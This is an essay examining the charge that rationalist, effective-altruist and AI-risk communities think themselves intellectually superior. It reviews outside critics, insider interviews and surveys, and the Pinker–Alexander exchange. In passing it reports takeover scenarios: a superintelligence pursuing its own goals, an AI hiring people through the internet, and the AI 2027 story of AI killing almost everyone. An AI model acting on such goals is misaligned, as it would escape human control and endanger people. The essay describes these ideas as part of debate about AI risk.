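# Perceived intellectual superiority in the AI-risk and rationalist communities: the criticism, the evidence and the effect on public reception

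## Who these communities are and what they are accused of

The rationalist community, effective altruism and the AI-risk community are three overlapping groups that play a large part in debates over artificial intelligence. The rationalists are readers and writers who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (Astral Codex Ten since 2021) to learn to reason better. They are unrelated to the rationalist school of philosophy associated with Descartes. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. The AI-risk community is made up of researchers and advocates who work on the risk that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Outsiders, and some insiders, complain that people in these groups think they are smarter or more clear-headed than everyone else. Some add that this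 makes others less willing to listen to the groups' warnings.

### How the groups began and where they overlap

Around 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, set up a mailing list called SL4 for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits. According to LessWrong's *history of less wrong*, he often complained on the list that other members could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach people Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. He then turned to AI safety research. After making less progress than he wanted, he decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the research required, so that he could find and train more researchers.

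The teaching began in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In early 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to start LessWrong, a community blog "devoted to refining the art of human rationality", according to a description quoted on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. LessWrong was therefore meant from the start both to teach reasoning in general and to supply people for AI safety. The community's own account of its history also includes impatience with how other people think.

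Yudkowsky's posts, known as the Sequences, became the founding texts. In LessWrong's 2024 census, 22% of respondents who said how they had found the site named his *Harry Potter* fan fiction, more than any other source. Two organisations in Berkeley, California, developed alongside the blogs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, works on the risk from AI, and its offshoot, the Center for Applied Rationality, runs workshops on reasoning.

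Effective altruism, by contrast, was founded by the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who drew on Peter Singer's arguments about the duty to help distant strangers. The name dates from 2011. Its members give to global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes, and they fund much of the work on AI safety. The movement's ties to the rationalists were closest in its early years. In 2014, about 39% of respondents to its own survey had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. By 2024 that share had fallen to single digits, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours accounted for nearly 16%.

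Effective altruists, rationalists and people worried about AI risk overlap only partly. Many effective altruists care mainly about malaria or factory farming. Of the 279 people who volunteered answers to LessWrong's 2024 census, about 15% worked or studied in AI and more than a third in ordinary programming and IT. Concern about AI also extends well beyond these communities. Hundreds of AI professors and the heads of major AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Some people who fear AI reject effective altruism. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the two usual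 camps, one worried about present harms such as biased software and the other about extinction, as stereotypes. They argue that the camps overlap, disagree internally and leave many people out.

Outsiders often have little reason to distinguish between these communities. Josh Marshall, founder of the news site Talking Points Memo, coined the phrase "REL nexus" in the site's article *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*. He said he grouped rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) under one name for simplicity. The shorthand is fair enough, but it misleads readers about what the evidence shows. A pompous post on LessWrong is almost no evidence about a machine learning professor who signed a statement, and a survey of effective altruists cannot establish what rationalists think of themselves.

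### Why the charge clings to a movement for better reasoning

The rationalists set out to think better. Anyone who believes that the project has worked, even a little, must also believe, whether or not they say so, that its members reason better than they used to, and probably better than similar people who never tried. Most movements make claims about the world instead. Members of an environmental group, for example, can believe that the climate matters more than governments admit without holding any view about their own reasoning ability.

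The communities' vocabulary makes the comparison with other people more obvious. Marshall began to read about the rationalists in earnest after a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 drew mass attention to these groups. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* he wondered how they had "secured exclusive branding rights" to the word rationalism. "Effective altruism" similarly suggests that other people's altruism is ineffective. Bristow and colleagues note that "long term", as a label for one's own concerns, can sound self-congratulatory because it implies farsightedness. The organiser of the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) wanted to learn what works for "raising the sanity waterline", a friendly aim, but one that implies many people are below the line. Yudkowsky's manner adds to the problem.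 A list of criticisms on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research, gives his "self-professed intelligence" as one reason his critics dislike him so much.

Yet the founding ideas are modest. The name LessWrong implies making fewer errors, not possessing the truth, and the team that now runs the site lists overconfidence first among the biases that Overcoming Bias set out to counter. The lesson that people fool themselves applies to the reader as much as to anyone else. These ideas probably make the community's reputation worse, because bluster that would look like a character trait in a hedge-fund manager looks like hypocrisy in someone who has written at length about overconfidence.

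For years, very few experts shared the warning about AI, so those who gave it had to explain why so many intelligent people had missed the danger. To a community that studies errors of reasoning, such an error is the most obvious explanation. It may be correct in some cases, but the people it describes are unlikely to welcome it.

### Five claims inside one accusation

Someone who calls these communities arrogant may mean any of five things.

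1. Members overrate their own intelligence. An example would be a forum regular who believes that he reasons better than 99 people in 100 when a good test would place him above 90.
2. They treat intelligence as the main measure of a person. A grant committee would do this if it passed over a reliable, well-liked applicant for a more brilliant one with whom nobody could work.
3. They dismiss outside experts. The writer Sheon Han, in *Rat Traps*, an essay of 2024, complains that Yudkowsky took on the question of a universal basic income without seriously engaging with the research on it.
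4. They recruit from a narrow elite. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint, from researchers on AI's present harms, that people who work on extinction risk come mostly from elite institutions and a few demographic groups.
5. They talk down to people. Han hears condescension in the same piece on basic income, where Yudkowsky corrects friends whom he calls "quite sensible and reasonable".

People often make these claims together, but none of them entails another. A man may think himself a genius and still choose his friends and colleagues for their kindness. A student may value intelligence above everything and underrate her own because she compares herself with the cleverest people she has read. Someone may ignore a whole profession out of laziness, or because its forecasts have been poor, without having an inflated view of their own ability. A doctor can patronise a patient without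 overrating herself, and good manners can hide contempt for other people's intelligence.

Narrow recruitment is the easiest of the five to misread. In the 2024 survey, about 18% of people had first heard of effective altruism through personal contact, more than through any other source. A movement that spreads through friends will tend to stay near where it started, in this case Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, whatever its members think of people elsewhere. The narrowness is therefore poor evidence of contempt, though it may still do harm by leaving the group ignorant of how others live.

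Answering one of these accusations often leaves the others unanswered. High test scores would partly rebut the charge that members overrate themselves, but not the charge that they are condescending. A courteous spokesman would address the condescension without showing whether the members he represents listen to experts.

### Attitude, perception and effect

Each of the five claims can also involve an attitude, a perception and an effect. The attitude is what members think of themselves and others. The perception is what other people believe members think, and the effect is how that perception changes trust, public support or recruitment. One doesn't always lead to the next, since a conceited group may seem humble and a group that seems conceited may lose no support. Writers on the subject often treat evidence of one as proof of another.

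Evidence about the attitude has to come from members themselves, either from how they rate their own abilities and beliefs or from how they hire, fund and argue. Four terms from psychology and forecasting help distinguish the kinds of evidence.

Overplacement means ranking oneself higher relative to other people than the facts warrant. Someone who scores better than 95% of test-takers and guesses 90% has a high opinion of himself but is not overplacing himself. To show that rationalists overplace themselves, critics therefore need evidence of where rationalists actually rank, as well as evidence that they consider themselves above average.

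Belief superiority is the conviction that one's own view on an issue is more correct than other people's. It differs from certainty, because a person may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 20% and still be quite sure that anybody who says 1% or 90% has thought about it less well. This attitude is easy to miss in people who habitually speak in probabilities, since giving a probability sounds cautious.

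Intellectual humility is a willingness to recognise that one's beliefs may be wrong and one's knowledge limited. Psychologists usually measure it by questionnaire, which is a problem in a community that admires the trait, because its members know which answers look humble.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. If she makes a hundred predictions at 90% and only 75 come true, she is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Someone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but has no ability to predict individual tosses. Because calibration is measured against events, people can also be well calibrated about the world and still overestimate how they rank among their peers.

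Researchers can study this perception only by asking the people who hold it or reading what they write. A hostile essay is good evidence that its author finds rationalists arrogant, but much weaker evidence that they are. Members of these communities can also misjudge one another. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report on a survey of about 125 researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Respondents rated on five-point scales how far they agreed with various statements and how far they thought the community as a whole agreed. They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much they valued a strong work ethic, collaboration and people skills. Berg and colleagues suggest that most researchers consider intelligence necessary but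 not sufficient, yet believe that everyone else considers it more or less sufficient.

If that is right, a field can have a reputation, even among its own members, for valuing cleverness far more than those members do. The result calls for caution because Berg and colleagues found nearly all their respondents by posting on LessWrong, and a ratio taken from five-point scales is rough. People may also play down their own regard for intelligence because it sounds snobbish, and be more candid about their colleagues, in which case the guesses could be closer to the truth than the self-reports.

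The effect is the hardest of the three to establish. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which randomly chosen audiences hear the same claim from different speakers. Any difference in belief is then a messenger effect, which means it is due to who makes the claim and not to its content. Without such experiments, it is easy to confuse cause and consequence, because readers who already think it absurd that AI could kill everyone may find the people who say so conceited for that reason. Researchers also have to distinguish arrogance from other faults in a messenger. Marshall wrote that the number of AI "doomers" in these circles gave him "a lot of pause", though he warned his readers not to conclude from this that AI is safe. He objected mainly to the ideas of effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists, which he considered absurd, and a humbler tone would not have changed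 those ideas.

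## The case made by outside critics

Like Marshall, most outsiders who have criticised these communities at length start with the ideas and then ask what sort of people would believe them. In the commentary that followed the September 2026 resignation from Anthropic, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) described a subculture of people who believe they "think more clearly than everyone else". Critics have explained that confidence in four ways: members overrate the power of intelligence, mistake the use of numbers for humility, inherited a habit of ranking people from the eugenicists, or picked up their confidence at elite universities.

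### Clever people and the power of cleverness

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski told a conference in Zagreb that very clever people are especially prone to believing in a dangerous superintelligence. He published the talk on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He was answering the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* warned that a machine able to improve its own design could quickly surpass human intelligence and pursue its own goals at our expense.

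Some of Cegłowski's objections concern the limits of intelligence. He argued that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a reluctant cat into a carrier, and that when Australian soldiers took machine guns to a population of emus in the 1930s, the birds scattered and the soldiers failed to defeat them. The smartest person he ever met, he said, was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft. He also argued that making a microchip takes a whole civilisation, so Intel's best designers would need centuries to produce one if they were stranded on a desert island. In his view, clever people who imagine an all-powerful mind are looking at an enlarged picture of themselves. He compared them to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard who mistake their own flashlight shadows on the tent for a monster.

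His other objections are about the believers. Cegłowski admitted that many of them are "freakishly smart" and could easily out-argue him, but he did not think this was a reason to agree with them. He knew he was easily persuaded, and he found a remedy in an essay by Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten and is one of the best-known rationalists. As a young man, Alexander had read a series of crank histories and found each of them convincing. He then noticed that they contradicted one another, and concluded that he could not trust his own sense of being convinced. Cegłowski thought people like this should consider the arguer as well as the argument. If visitors in funny robes make an unanswerable case that a UFO is coming, their robes are still a reason for doubt. He saw similar warning signs in the AI-risk movement's grandiosity, its promises of immortality, its heroes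 charged with saving the world and its need for money. He had also seen rationalists call people they considered ineffective "Non Player Characters", the term for video game characters that no player controls.

The blogger Rao (2021), in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, put the diagnosis in fewer words: clever people overestimate the cosmic importance of cleverness.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, replied to Cegłowski point by point. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) argues that a program with an internet connection can trade shares, send email and hire people, so it could pay someone to deal with the cat. It wouldn't be stuck alone on an island either, because a computer can copy a skilled mind as often as the hardware allows. In the more important part of the reply, about the robes, MIRI argues that a useful objection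 has to be easier to raise against false ideas than against true ones, and that remarks about the kind of person who holds an idea fail that test. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, a sceptic could have dismissed him as another megalomaniac.

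This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the believers' character that they are wrong. It is less help to someone like Cegłowski, who did not trust himself to judge the arguments. MIRI grants that a crankish appearance counts for something until one has heard the arguments, but says the arguments should decide after that. Most of the public is in Cegłowski's position and has to go by who else believes the claim. By that test, the warning looks much more respectable than it did in 2016. MIRI could list ten prominent AI researchers who supported it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

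A determined critic could reply that AI researchers share the weakness, since they have also done well by being clever. But the suspicion is then almost impossible to test, because every intelligent person who disagrees with it counts as further evidence for it.

If the diagnosis is right, it supports the claim that these communities treat intelligence as the main measure of a person. The remark about non-player characters, if common, would support the claim that they talk down to people. The diagnosis does little to show that members overrate their own intelligence, because people can exaggerate what a genius could achieve without thinking they are geniuses themselves.

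### Pinker, Alexander and the meaning of "more intelligent"

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has made a more careful version of this argument for more than ten years, starting from what intelligence is. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He thought it telling that so many "techno-prophets" never imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no urge to dominate. His book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) brought his scepticism to a much wider readership. In an extract published by Popular Science, *We're told to fear robots*, he argues that pessimists fall back on predicting catastrophe once the evidence has forced them to admit that life is getting better.

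Pinker set out his view of intelligence more fully in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published on Aaronson's blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball tactic that is intelligent for a team trying to win, for example, is stupid for a team trying to lose. He argued that there are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and no single quantity that a machine could keep accumulating until it was omnipotent. He expected "better and better gadgets" instead, and wrote that only someone who regards intelligence as "some all-powerful elixir" would care whether the best program for driving a car was also a good babysitter.

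Aaronson admitted that he could not define general intelligence, but he argued that nearly everyone would call a simulation of Einstein superintelligent if it thought a thousand times faster than the original. Pinker replied that Einstein's judgement was often poor outside his own field, and that speed is of limited use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If every component added to a theory doubles the number of candidates, a search that runs a thousand times faster can cope with only about ten more components, because ten doublings multiply the total by 1,024. Aaronson objected that Einstein did not search blindly, and that the simulation would have his gift for finding the right theory as well as the extra speed. That seems right, but it doesn't answer another of Pinker's points, that particle accelerators and clinical trials would still produce data no faster than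 before.

Critics had caught GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, making absurd mistakes in common sense and arithmetic. Alexander, who took part in the wider discussion, expected larger models to stop making them, a prediction that time could test. Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it," and added that even success would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence.

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, frustrated by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him on X to a public debate and told him he had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He compared the challenge to a duel and said he would fire into the ground, because formal debates reward "zingers and gotchas" and do little to establish the truth. He called Alexander's brilliance enviable, described them both as rationalists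 and apologised for any unintended offence. He still held that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, but said he had attacked ideas and never people. Alexander did not accept this. He had accused Pinker of making or spreading claims that people fear AI because they are male, or should not be trusted because they live unconventionally, which is the kind of argument Cegłowski had made about the robes.

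Alexander (2026) replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the models will at some point pass human beings. His argument, he said, needs no deeper theory of intelligence than that. He accepted that progress will level off eventually, but argued that nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just short of the human level. He disputed the idea of many separate intelligences by citing research on rats, primates and birds, in which animals that do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. He said that the AI models that translate best likewise write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. He also reviewed Pinker's predictions, writing that GPT-4 easily did the sums GPT-3 had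 got wrong and that an OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander was right about the blunders and Pinker was wrong. The models' abilities have also improved together, which counts against Pinker's claim that there are as many intelligences as goals. Pinker accepts something similar for human beings. He told Aaronson that the general factor in IQ tests is like horsepower, a meaningful quantity that does not explain how cars move. But a car with more horsepower is still faster, whether or not its driver understands the engine. Pinker's argument about omnipotence is stronger. A series of increasingly intelligent models can show that machines will overtake people, but it cannot by itself show how much a superhuman machine could do in a world of slow experiments and physical limits, or what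 it would want.

The letter was also hostile. Alexander began with jokes and said he felt a little bad about the podcasters who had pestered Pinker to accept. He then called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", said he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels, and said he would have liked to read Pinker's words back to him and watch him "squirm". Much of this is comic exaggeration, and Pinker had brought up duelling first. Readers who already suspected rationalists of talking down to people would still find support for that suspicion in the letter. But the letter is weak evidence about the whole community, because it comes from one man who believed that Pinker had spent years insulting him and his friends.

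Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, using a taunt from Alexander's letter, "Really? Really?", as his first heading. He opened with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Alongside it, he cited Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three.

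Pinker did not give up his view of intelligence. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in Rand's voice, gives him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, then deducts half a point for taking fifty pages to say so. Robbins also notes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. One remaining difference has little to do with the nature of intelligence. Pinker is reassured that the machines depend on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control.

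### Doubt inside the model and doubt about it

Pinker's essay dismissed Alexander's odds of extinction as "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. Four days after publishing the essay, Pinker was a guest on the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), whose programme notes include the question of where such "precise-sounding estimates" come from. The complaint here is that the numbers have no basis. Venkatesh Rao has a different complaint, which would apply even if every number were sound.

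Rao began blogging at about the same time as Overcoming Bias and has many friends among the rationalists, so he is less of an outsider than Cegłowski or Pinker. His *EA Safety*, published in September (Rao, 2026), is about the "EA formation", his term for effective altruism, rationalism, AI safety and the parts of the AI industry that share their habits of thought. He argued that its members are good at expressing uncertainty in numbers but bad at doubting the concepts that produce the numbers. In his account, they readily move from 80% confidence to 60% but are much slower to ask what counts as value, which futures matter, what evidence to admit and who is entitled to set the priorities. He concluded that their probabilities and confidence intervals create "an impressive surface of epistemic modesty" over premises that hardly anyone re-examines.

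An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. A donor with a million dollars must choose between mosquito nets, which would save 200 lives, and a research project that might make AI safer. If the project works, it will lower the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. The donor counts everyone who might ever live, say a trillion people, so a successful project is worth 1,000 lives on average. To allow for her uncertainty, she gives the project only a 60% chance of working, which makes it worth 600 lives. When a colleague says 60% is too generous, the donor cuts it to 30%, and the project is still worth more than the nets, at 300 lives to 200.

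Suppose she counts only the eight billion people alive today. A project that works is then worth eight lives, and at 60% it is worth about five. The nets save forty times as many. Halving the probability changed the project's value by a factor of two, while the decision about whom to count changed it by a factor of 125, yet only the probability looked like an admission of doubt. A health minister in a country with malaria might object to the whole exercise because the parents whose children are at risk had no say in it, and the calculation has no place for that objection.

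The donor could reply that she can treat her moral premises the same way, by giving some weight to each view about future people and recalculating. Her doubt about the framing then becomes one more probability. But this is the habit Rao criticizes. He says that when people disagree about values that no common scale can measure, the movement tends to assume better analysis will resolve the disagreement, when it should recognize a limit to what its analysis can decide.

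A better reply is that members do sometimes doubt their models in public. MIRI ended its answer to Cegłowski with a list of five propositions and said that giving up any one of them would make its author much more sympathetic to Cegłowski's case. One was that a machine can gain power without gaining benevolence, and another was that self-improvement could double a machine's abilities within weeks. Publishing such a list suggests that they can imagine their model being wrong. However, all five propositions are about minds, machines and economic incentives, so the list leaves out the premises that worry Rao most, which are about what is valuable and who should decide.

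The movement's stated probabilities also count in its favour, because forecasters can compare them with events and find them inaccurate, which they cannot do with a vague warning. Most schools of thought, too, leave their deepest premises unquestioned. Rao replies that most of them do not direct careers, institutions and large amounts of capital.

Of the four, his argument best supports the claim that these communities dismiss outside experts, if "experts" includes people whose knowledge comes from another discipline, a moral tradition or practical work. It also describes a form of belief superiority, because the donor could be willing to revise every one of her estimates and still never consider that someone who refuses to make such estimates might understand the matter better.

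### An ancestry in eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most serious of the four accusations in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are related movements that hope to remake human beings through technology, create superhuman intelligence or spread through space. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share some people and ideas and continue the tradition of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Silva and Oduro (2026) take up the argument in *Whose Safety?* and add that the bundle relies on the early eugenicists' ideas of IQ and intelligence.

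In its strongest form, the critics' argument starts with the early eugenicists, who treated intelligence as a quantity that people have more or less of and used it to rank individuals and races. Pinker complains that believers in AI doom imagine a scale that runs from animals through dull and clever people to superintelligence. The argument is that anyone who thinks this way has kept the eugenicists' ranking and extended it upward, and could easily come to believe that those ranked higher matter more or should decide for those below.

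Critics can point to at least one influential person who ranked races by intelligence. Jacobin's *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century* (2023) recounts an email that Bostrom sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996. He wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people, cited racial differences in IQ, and said he liked the sentence and thought it true. Bostrom apologised for the email in January 2023. The email is evidence of what one founder of the field wrote at the time and what others on the list might read there.

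The best reply is that shared ancestry does not show what members believe now. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and nobody suspects statisticians of eugenics for using it. A critic might answer that correlation is easy to separate from Galton's politics, whereas ranking people by intelligence was central to them. That is fair, but believing that people differ in intelligence is not the same as believing that they differ in worth. In his letter, Alexander appeals to the general factor of intelligence and reminds Pinker that Pinker has defended it in writing. If accepting IQ research made someone an heir of the eugenicists, then Pinker, one of the AI-risk movement's most prominent critics, would be one too.

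Silva and Oduro looked for the effects of this ancestry in published research, using language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook papers on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

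These figures show a striking division of labour, but the method accounts for some of it. Each paper could go into only one class, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while the definition of safety did not, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally have counted as ethics. The counts also measure what researchers write about, not what they think of other people's intelligence, and many people who write safety papers have no connection with the rationalists or effective altruists. Silva and Oduro themselves quote the physicist Max Tegmark, who said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Someone who believes that will neglect racial bias and most other problems, whatever they think about IQ.

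The ancestry argument is therefore more a reason to look for evidence that members treat intelligence as the main measure of a person than evidence in itself. The survey by Berg and colleagues is mild evidence that they don't, since alignment researchers valued intelligence less than they assumed their colleagues did.

### Class and elite universities

Jacobin also offers a social explanation, blaming effective altruism on "elite arrogance and naivete", with help from billionaires. It finds even the name of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford grandiose. This is more an insult than an explanation, but the philosopher Alice Crary does explain how a privileged position could turn into intellectual confidence.

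In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary (2021) criticises the movement's method. Effective altruists try to judge where money will do the most good from what some of them call "the point of view of the universe", without favouring the people or causes they happen to care about. Crary denies that anyone can see what matters from there. She argues that some values are as real as anything else but visible only to people with the right experience and sensitivity. On her view, people who think they have reached a neutral standpoint will read their own outlook into it, taking the views of comfortable people for impartial reason and the protests of less comfortable people for bias. This helps to explain the attitude she finds among the movement's champions that they have "no serious critics".

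Her main example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates other charities. Of the nine groups it recommended most highly in 2019, at least eight worked on farmed animals, and six of those mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluators said they had more confidence in their estimates of such short-term gains than in estimates of long-term change to the system. Crary thinks this approach undervalues groups such as the vegan organisations in Black and Brown neighbourhoods of American cities, whose work through churches and local markets is harder to count than leafleting.

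Crary reports that effective altruists have acknowledged that some of their programmes relied too heavily on what is easy to measure. They propose assessing more kinds of action, including campaigns to change institutions, with help from history and political theory. She considers this inadequate because a campaign to change a society's values cannot be judged by adding up its effects. But a donor with a limited budget still has to choose between the leaflets and the churches, even if they refuse to compare them. A donor who relies on a trained moral sense may also be relying on the tastes of their class.

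Crary's essay supports the claim that these communities dismiss outside experts, since she names a body of philosophy that she says effective altruism ignores. It also bears on the claim that they recruit from a narrow elite, since she mentions the charge that effective altruism has been a homogeneous movement of middle-class white men. Several of the movement's organisations have responded by trying to become more diverse. She doubts that this will achieve much, because newcomers whose traditions reject the impartial standpoint would have to set aside their objections to take part.

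An elite education is a weaker explanation of the confidence itself. Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, the philosophers Crary draws on for her alternative, were also at Oxford. Crary puts more weight on money. She argues that effective altruism has flourished because it fits comfortably with capitalism and encourages people to take highly paid jobs and give away part of what they earn. Neither explanation fits the rationalists very well, because Yudkowsky taught himself and was impatient with other people's reasoning years before effective altruism had a name or any donors.

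## The case made by members and former members

The people who criticise these communities from inside mostly think that AI could kill everyone, or at least that the danger is worth devoting a career to. Cegłowski and Pinker find that belief preposterous. The inside critics object instead to how the communities work, saying that members talk mainly to one another, rediscover what other fields already know, and trust a few leaders too much.

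### What seventeen insiders counted as mistakes

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI-safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. FAR.AI, an AI-safety research organisation, published the results. McLean chose interviewees for their variety of opinion and background, their seniority, and how easily he could track them down. He asked, among other things, whether the AI-safety community had made any big mistakes.

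Nine of the 17 thought it had relied too heavily on abstract argument, especially Yudkowsky's in the Sequences and Bostrom's in *Superintelligence*. Eight called it too insular. Six said it communicated badly with the wider world, and four of those six said this was because some of its voices were too extreme or weird. Four thought members deferred too much to a handful of leaders. These numbers are minimums, since others among the 17 may have held the same views without mentioning them.

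There was no consensus. The researcher David Krueger thought advocates were too timid about using phrases like "AI might take over", which he considered good for getting attention. Three people opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development and one supported it. A reader who commented on the results suspected that the list came from two camps complaining about each other, one that wanted the movement to be less theoretical, insular and extreme, and another that wanted it to think more independently and keep its distance from the AI companies.

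The sample also explains part of the contrast with the outside critics. Everyone McLean interviewed was at least somewhat persuaded that AI threatens human existence, and people who stop believing this tend to leave the field, so nobody was likely to call the whole idea absurd. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but the few MIRI staff McLean invited were unavailable, so the interviews do not include its response.

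"Insular" covered several faults. Some interviewees said the community had dismissed researchers on AI ethics, or published on LessWrong, where academics would never see the work. Others objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argued that researchers with a background in computing treat "human values" as a fixed list that they can draw up from common sense. She said social scientists see values as the changing product of how people deal with one another. Most of these comments support the claim that members dismiss outside experts, but few show that members overrate their own intelligence.

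Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, came closest to the popular accusation. She suspected that the rationalists had kept to themselves on purpose, partly to avoid having too many "dumb" people involved, and she recalled AI-safety people complaining about stupid or irrational newcomers. Outsiders would rarely hear such conversations, but this is one campaigner's recollection, and she disagreed with much of the field about strategy.

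The complaint about theory has become outdated fastest. Evan Hubinger, another interviewee, defended MIRI's early work, arguing that there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. He thought the best work was now all empirical, and other interviewees were also happier with recent research. The complaint about insularity has lasted longer. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, still cited McLean's interviews and described a field built on the idea that a small group of very smart people could save the world without anyone's help or permission. But it also gave a tactical reason for the secrecy, which was that many insiders had feared publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. A person can prefer closed meetings for that reason without despising outsiders.

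### Rediscovering what others know

Han had read rationalist blogs since 2015 but had never joined LessWrong or gone to a meetup, so he is a disappointed reader rather than a former member. In his account, the bloggers draw on the same few books, such as James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, and otherwise mostly cite one another. Writers who learn this way can easily mistake an old idea for a new one. Han thinks Yudkowsky's self-teaching makes his work distinctive but also leads him to reinvent existing ideas. He compares the community to a fandom, with Scott Alexander as the father whose approval everybody craves. But he credits the best of these writers with explaining difficult subjects well, and with seeing how serious Covid-19 was while others played it down.

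A LessWrong member who had studied Alzheimer's disease in depth wrote on the site that other members held strong opinions about the disease and looked down on the scientists who study it, but had barely engaged with the research. The member reported having argued the matter in detail perhaps five to ten times. Each time, the member said, the opponent came to agree that the scientists understood far more than the opponent had thought, and that there was a compelling case for the amyloid hypothesis, according to which the build-up of a protein in the brain causes the disease.

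The opponents were worse than the stereotype in being overconfident before they had done the reading, but better in changing their minds when somebody who had done it explained. The member still worried that one opponent, despite giving thanks for the corrections, showed no sign of becoming more careful about the next subject. The only account of these arguments comes from the member, who won them.

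The list of criticisms on the community's own wiki mainly records what outsiders say: that LessWrong is a cult led by Yudkowsky, that it is too close to neoreaction (an anti-democratic movement), that it exaggerates the danger from AI, and that transhumanist ideas such as freezing the dead are fringe. Some entries include a rebuttal, such as the note that Yudkowsky and Alexander have both rejected neoreaction. The list does not mention that members accuse one another of ignoring experts and following leaders. The closest it comes to describing a belief in special reasoning is a remark about Yudkowsky's "self-professed intelligence".

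### The promise of a better way to think

The most direct challenge to the rationalists' confidence in their own reasoning came early, from a sympathetic outsider. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed MIRI when it was still called the Singularity Institute. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) listed among the institute's weaknesses an "apparent poorly grounded belief" in its own superior general rationality.

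He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he thought that writing essays about rationality no more proves that someone is rational than writing essays about basketball proves that someone can play. He thought better evidence would be successful businesses, major prizes, clear innovations, or wealth and power. He took this standard partly from Yudkowsky, who had warned readers to be careful about defining the rationalist as anyone other than the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility".

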